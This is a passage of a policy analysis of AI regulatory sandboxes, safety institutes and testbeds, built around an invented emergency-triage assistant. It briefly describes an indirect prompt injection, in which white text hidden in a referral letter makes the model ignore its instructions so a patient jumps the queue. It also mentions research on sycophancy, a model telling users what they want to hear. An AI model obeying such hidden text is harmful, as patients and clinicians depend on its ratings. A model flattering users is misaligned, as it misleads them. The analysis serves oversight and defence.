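Measures to attract firms can also make a sandbox less useful to the public. Spain promised to keep participants' business secrets and data permanently confidential, which limits what others can learn. Some scholars want a successful exit from a sandbox to bring a presumption of compliance. That would save firms from repeating work, but it would also write into law the seal of approval that critics fear. Luxembourg has planned a compromise in which its sandbox gives an "assurance of compliance" and independent certifiers issue the certificate, though customers may not notice the difference.

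The Digital Omnibus further reduces the appeal of sandboxes by delaying the high-risk duties, which makes it easier for firms to skip the sandbox and wait for the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time.

### Could countries compete by being lenient?

Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms choose the most lenient authority. Governments have a reason to be lenient, because they hope a sandbox will attract AI companies. Suppose a country has 5% of the EU's population and a firm sells its product evenly across the Union. The country may get most of the firm's jobs and tax payments, while 95% of any harm falls on people elsewhere. The Act could strengthen this incentive, because it aims to give participation in any national sandbox the same legal effect throughout the EU. A careless authority's report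 would then count as much as a careful one's.

The AI Act limits how far countries can compete by offering lenient sandboxes. No national sandbox can exempt a product from the Act's requirements, and an exit report is not a licence, so authorities elsewhere can still act against a dangerous product. An authority could still be lenient, for example by asking for fewer tests or reading an unclear duty generously, and a firm that follows such advice in good faith is protected from fines. With so few sandboxes running, nobody has yet shown that countries compete this way. The fear comes mainly from experience with financial rules and data protection.

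Article 58 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act with common rules for sandboxes to avoid "fragmentation across the Union". Such rules can stop a country from competing by skipping steps, but they have much less effect on how strictly officials judge a product.

Even the draft's entry criteria leave room for differences. One is a project's "economic viability", which the EU's data protection supervisor thinks authorities may find impossible to assess (EDPS, 2026). The criterion is not in the Act, and the supervisor wants objective measures if it stays. An authority eager for investment could use a vague viability test to favour the firms it hopes to keep.

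Sending the same anonymous case to several authorities and comparing their advice would directly check how strict they are. If one regularly asked for less than the others, the AI Board could require it to explain why before other countries relied on its reports.

### The people in the trials

The people affected by a product in a sandbox usually have no say in whether the firm enters it. Even where the law requires their consent, a person who needs a job may not feel free to refuse a trial of hiring software. The Act's exception for reusing personal data can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Critics also argue that protection from fines removes a penalty meant to deter harm. Their case is stronger against American schemes that suspend a rule altogether.

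EDPS also found gaps in the draft common rules. An authority may stop a trial that threatens fundamental rights, but the rules do not clearly require it to consult the public bodies that specialise in those rights. EDPS also wants each sandbox plan to list the kinds of personal data involved and the safeguards for that data.

The main reply is that people are better protected in a supervised trial than in an unsupervised launch. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's sandboxes as "co-regulatory spaces" in which the authority can suspend or end a trial. The firm also remains liable for any harm. These are real protections, but the argument relies on legal powers, not on a record of authorities using them.

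Liability protects people only if they can discover the harm and afford to claim. The Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so protection depends largely on national law. Ahern suggests requiring sandbox participants to carry insurance that would compensate third parties, as Britain did for automated vehicles in 2018. This would protect the public without exposing small firms to financial ruin.

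The power to stop a trial helps only if somebody notices the harm, and small trials make that hard. Suppose loan software wrongly refuses 10% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another. With 100 applicants in each group, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about four times in five. The firm would need nearly 700 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which would expose more people to the fault.

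Firms can avoid much of this conflict by first running the software alongside the existing process without acting on its output, as the note-taking company did in the Airlock. Regulators could make that the normal first stage and allow live decisions only after the software passes it.

### A study that could settle the question

There is no fair comparison of harm between firms admitted to sandboxes and firms left out. When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the authority could choose among them by lottery, so that any later differences between the two groups would be due to either the sandbox or chance. If officials insist on ranking applicants, they could at least give researchers the scores, so that researchers could compare firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it.

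One country would have too few firms for a randomized trial of sandboxes. If 20% of comparable products caused a serious incident within two years of launch and a sandbox halved that share, researchers would need about 200 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spain's 12 systems are far too few. If all 27 member states held a lottery for 12 places each, a single round would supply 324 participants. The comparison group would need at least 200 suitable firms that lost the draw and agreed to be followed.

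The researchers would have to follow every firm in the lottery, including those that left the sandbox or dropped their product. Otherwise, a scheme could appear safe because its worst products never reached the market. The researchers should count a dropped product as a benefit if it was dangerous, but as a drawback if it was good and the firm abandoned it because the trial took too long.

Reviewers should define incidents the same way for both groups. Officials watch sandbox firms more closely and will hear about more of their mistakes, so reviewers should use complaints, inspections and compensation claims from both groups without knowing which firms took part. They should also count incidents per 10,000 decisions, because a simple total would make sandbox firms' products look worse if those firms raise more money and win more customers, as the British evidence suggests they might.

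Some of the groundwork for judging whether sandboxes make AI safer exists. Buscemi and colleagues divide a sandbox's work into 29 activities, including monitoring after participation, but note that tests for AI products lack common standards. According to The Brussels Times, the Council Recommendation agreed in December 2026 includes guidance on collecting and analysing trial results. Authorities could borrow that guidance for AI.

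Published guidance also helps the firms that lost the lottery, so comparing them with the winners would understate the sandbox's benefit. Researchers should therefore also check whether outsiders make fewer mistakes after an authority publishes what it learned. Fewer incidents per decision among the winners would give supporters the evidence they lack. But if the winners only raise more money and outsiders' products get no safer, the critics will have been right about the seal of approval.

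## Should institutes and sandboxes be joined?

Many of the products tested in sandboxes contain a model that a safety institute has already examined. An invented example shows what can get lost between the two tests. A start-up builds an assistant for emergency departments on a frontier model rented from a large developer. The assistant questions arriving patients, reads their referral letters and suggests to a nurse how urgently each person needs a doctor.

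### One product, four tests

Months before the assistant exists, the institute's red team finds that text hidden in a document can make the model ignore its instructions. A patient could then exploit the assistant by adding a line of white text to a referral letter to jump the queue. Later tests would probably miss this, because simulated patients don't cheat and few real patients would during a short trial. In Britain's AI Airlock, the safeguard against manipulation made no significant difference in real use for the same reason.

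The start-up then takes the assistant to a testbed to assess 20,000 simulated patients. Testbed staff have given 200 of them a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and the assistant rates 60 of those 200 as able to wait. If one real patient in 10,000 has this condition, a trial with 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of including none. A large hospital might see ten cases a year. At the same error rate, the assistant would wrongly rate about three of them as able to wait, and doctors could easily blame those errors on the condition being hard to recognise.

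In the sandbox, a medical regulator supervises a trial with 5,000 real patients. The assistant questions the patients, but nurses make the decisions without seeing its suggestions. It rated 94% of the simulated patients correctly but only 78% of the real ones, because real people forget symptoms or think them too minor to mention.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomized trial at Oxford in which language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used a source of their own choice. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. The trial used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at asking about what a patient leaves out. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, argued in a University of Oxford statement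 that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

Not every sandbox would test a system with live users. The MHRA explains that "real-world testing" in its Airlock sandbox uses retrospective or synthetic data and is not a clinical investigation. An assistant that questions patients would therefore need a further study with live conversations.

Nine months after the launch, the developer updates the model. The assistant now rates 5% of urgent patients too low, up from 2%, and nurses who have come to trust it rarely overrule it. No earlier test could have caught this, because the new version did not exist. At a hospital with 400 urgent patients a month, wrong ratings would rise from about 8 to 20 a month. The hospital would notice this quickly if it compared the ratings with what later happened to the patients. If it counted only serious injuries,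 and one wrong rating in 20 caused one, injuries would rise from about one every ten weeks to one a month. The hospital could need a year or more to tell that rise from chance.

| Stage | Fault found | Who holds the result | What others may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Hidden text overrides the model's instructions | The institute and the model's developer | The start-up and the testbed do not know the weakness exists |
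| Testbed | The assistant misjudges a rare emergency | The start-up and the testbed | The regulator sees the start-up's summary, but perhaps not the failed runs |
| Sandbox | Real patients leave out symptoms | The start-up and the regulator | The hospital may see a report, but not the full records |
| Use | A model update makes urgent patients wait | The hospital, and the start-up if the hospital shares its data | The developer and the institute may hear nothing |

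The first gap arises because the red team, as AISI describes it, serves governments and leading developers, which leaves out start-ups that rent a model.

Records from actual use can reveal that a system works less well for some patients, as an audit of Robot Laura shows. The system warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating, and had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes how the audit organisation Eticas compared the system's predictions with outcomes in 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system had flagged, the prediction was right for 68% of men but only 39% of women. The system also missed a disproportionate share of the at-risk women in that age group. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff and that the developer recalibrate the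 system.

### Where the bodies already meet

The US center's direct link to government buyers is its March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) on USAi, where federal agencies try AI models before buying them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the partners will write guidelines for testing models before use and build tools that let agencies measure performance afterwards. MeriTalk reports that the center will also choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests.

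An agency can refuse to buy a model that does badly in these tests, but USAi offers general tools such as chat and document summaries. A federal hospital could use it to compare models for summarising notes, but would still need a separate trial of a triage assistant.

Links with medical regulators are weaker. The Airlock's expert committee includes the NHS, the data protection regulator, the care inspectorate and independent AI specialists, but the MHRA does not list the AI Security Institute among the committee's members. DSIT, then the institute's parent department, had a seat on the Airlock's governing board. The Airlock's outside evaluators recommended more technical AI expertise within the programme, which the institute could help provide.

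Mental health would be a sensible place to start. The MHRA is recruiting products for an AI in Mental Health Airlock with NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. A regulator examining a therapy app could use the AI Security Institute's published research on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its survey of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

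On paper, the EU links its AI Office to national sandboxes. Buscemi and colleagues describe a system in which the Office receives feedback from the sandboxes and uses it to anticipate problems and adapt the rules. But the system does not ensure that national regulators hear about weaknesses the Office finds in models. In Singapore, the institute's government partner runs the sandbox, and private companies test the products.

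### Do institutes neglect systems already in use?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the institutes were designed for the wrong task. They write that the institutes' mandates don't include monitoring systems after release or measuring how those systems affect people. The criticism comes from an organisation that audits deployed systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, but its evidence is worth taking seriously. It found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of deployed systems published over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia.

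The US center's work shows that the criticism goes too far. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops. Staff from the GSA and the Department of Health and Human Services took part, and a researcher from the British institute reviewed a draft. The report divides monitoring into six kinds. A hospital using the triage assistant would check whether it still rates patients correctly, whether it stays online, how nurses use it, whether anyone can manipulate it, whether it complies with the law, and whether it has wider effects, such as longer waits for some groups.

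But Rao and colleagues record problems without making anyone responsible for solving them, and they list "Who monitors?" as an open question. They found that a developer often does not know how customers use its model unless they tell it. A hospital may be legally unable to share its logs because they contain patients' personal data. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

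Institutes therefore do study systems in use, contrary to the critics' claim, but the critics are right that no institute has a clear duty to inspect any particular system. The British institute's studies of persuasion and emotional support are about chatbots in general, and would not show that one hospital's assistant had started making urgent patients wait.

How much this matters depends on who else monitors the product. In Britain, the triage assistant's manufacturer must monitor it after sale under rules that the government strengthened in 2024. According to the MHRA, even these rules are designed for problems that appear as distinct incidents, whereas an AI system may change gradually. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that richer countries have other layers of scrutiny. In a country without a capable medical regulator, a faulty assistant could stay in use for years.

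Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Signals in the Noise*, though their concern was the loss of human control over AI. They interviewed 14 experts and found a large gap between testing models and monitoring their real use. They propose a separate international monitoring body, which safety institutes would help to obtain data that companies keep private. This seems more realistic than asking the institutes' small staffs to monitor every product.

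### What joining would gain and cost

The main benefit would be that a finding about one model could help protect every product built on it. Suppose 30 firms use the model behind the triage assistant, and each has a 10% chance of discovering the hidden-text weakness on its own. On average, three would find it. If the institute warned the regulators, all 30 could add a safeguard.

Information from regulators would also help the institute. If three hospitals and a bank reported strange behaviour in their AI products in the same week, the institute could check whether the products shared a model that had just changed. Each regulator alone would see only a minor fault in its own sector.

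There is some demand to change the rules for AI in healthcare. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that a British commission on medical AI received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. People who answer such calls are not a representative sample, and they may be dissatisfied with the rules without wanting institutes and sandboxes to be joined.

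The most serious objection is that developers might offer the institute less access, or insist on stricter confidentiality, if a test result could lead a medical regulator to suspend products.

Joining the two could also lead an institute to promote the AI it is supposed to test. The GSA says its partnership with the US center should help agencies adopt AI faster. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the planned AI Growth Lab would "unlock cross-economy growth", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are legitimate aims for a purchasing agency or a ministry, but an institute that shared responsibility for a sandbox's success would find it harder to report that the model behind half the sandbox's products was unsafe.

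Institutes and sandboxes also need different skills. An expert in jailbreaks may not know which symptoms suggest a torn aorta, and an emergency doctor is unlikely to know how to hide instructions in a letter. Supporters of joining can answer that this is a reason to put such people on the same team, but they can work together on a particular project without belonging to a single organisation.

### Three designs

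Governments could merge the bodies, require them to exchange certain findings, or have them share only test tools.

| | Merger | Formal channel | Shared tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | One body tests models and supervises product trials | Separate bodies must pass on specified findings | Each body runs its own tests with common software |
| Hidden text in a referral letter | Sandbox staff know of the weakness | The regulator receives a warning without the attack method | The start-up finds it only if it runs a suitable test |
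| Harmful model update | The same body can examine the product and the model | The regulator alerts the institute, which checks for wider effects | The hospital may notice, but need not tell anyone |
| Main drawback | Developers may restrict access | Warnings may be late or too vague | Most findings stay where they are |

An institute that merged with the medical regulator would still need links with other regulators, because the model behind the triage assistant may also be used in a bank's adviser and a school's tutoring program. The European AI Office comes closest to a merged body, since it supervises models and may run its own sandbox. But AI in medical devices is outside its remit, so it could not supervise the triage assistant's trial.

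Sharing tools is the cheapest way to join institutes and sandboxes, and it has already begun. Any testbed can use the AI Security Institute's Inspect software. Buscemi and colleagues are developing the Sandbox Configurator, an open-source framework for assembling the tests that a particular product needs. Common tools save small regulators money, but a start-up still won't learn about a weakness that the institute has found and kept confidential.

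A formal channel would fix that while leaving the bodies separate. For the triage assistant, the institute could send the MHRA a few lines naming the model version, warning that text in outside documents can override instructions, and recommending that products filter such text. The institute would keep the attack method secret. Developers could agree to these notices in their testing agreements and get 30 days to repair a weakness before the institute sends one, unless someone is already exploiting it.

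The MHRA would in turn tell the institute about faults that seem to come from the model, with patients' details removed. The MHRA would also need to know when a model changes. The NHS's Safe Summarisation tool, an Airlock project, has a plan for changes to its underlying model. Staff cannot put a new version into use until it passes checks on accuracy and completeness, and the same checks continue afterwards. A hospital could adopt this rule for the triage assistant and report any version that failed.

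The channel would also need a rule on publication, because officials can withhold an unwelcome result. In March 2020, Eticas delivered an audit of a Latin American government model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The model had missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. A public register could list the date of each notice, the model concerned and whether the regulator had acted, with details left out until a repair was available.

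The formal channel, supported by shared tools, looks like the best of the three designs. It gives most of the benefit of a merger without requiring the institute to supervise or promote any product. Britain could try it in the Airlock's third phase, which covers monitoring devices after sale. The institute would send a notice for each product whose underlying model it had tested, and the MHRA would record whether the notice changed the test plan. If 20 notices led to no changes, shared tools would be enough. If the notices exposed serious faults but developers began to withhold models, ministers would have a much stronger reason to make access compulsory.
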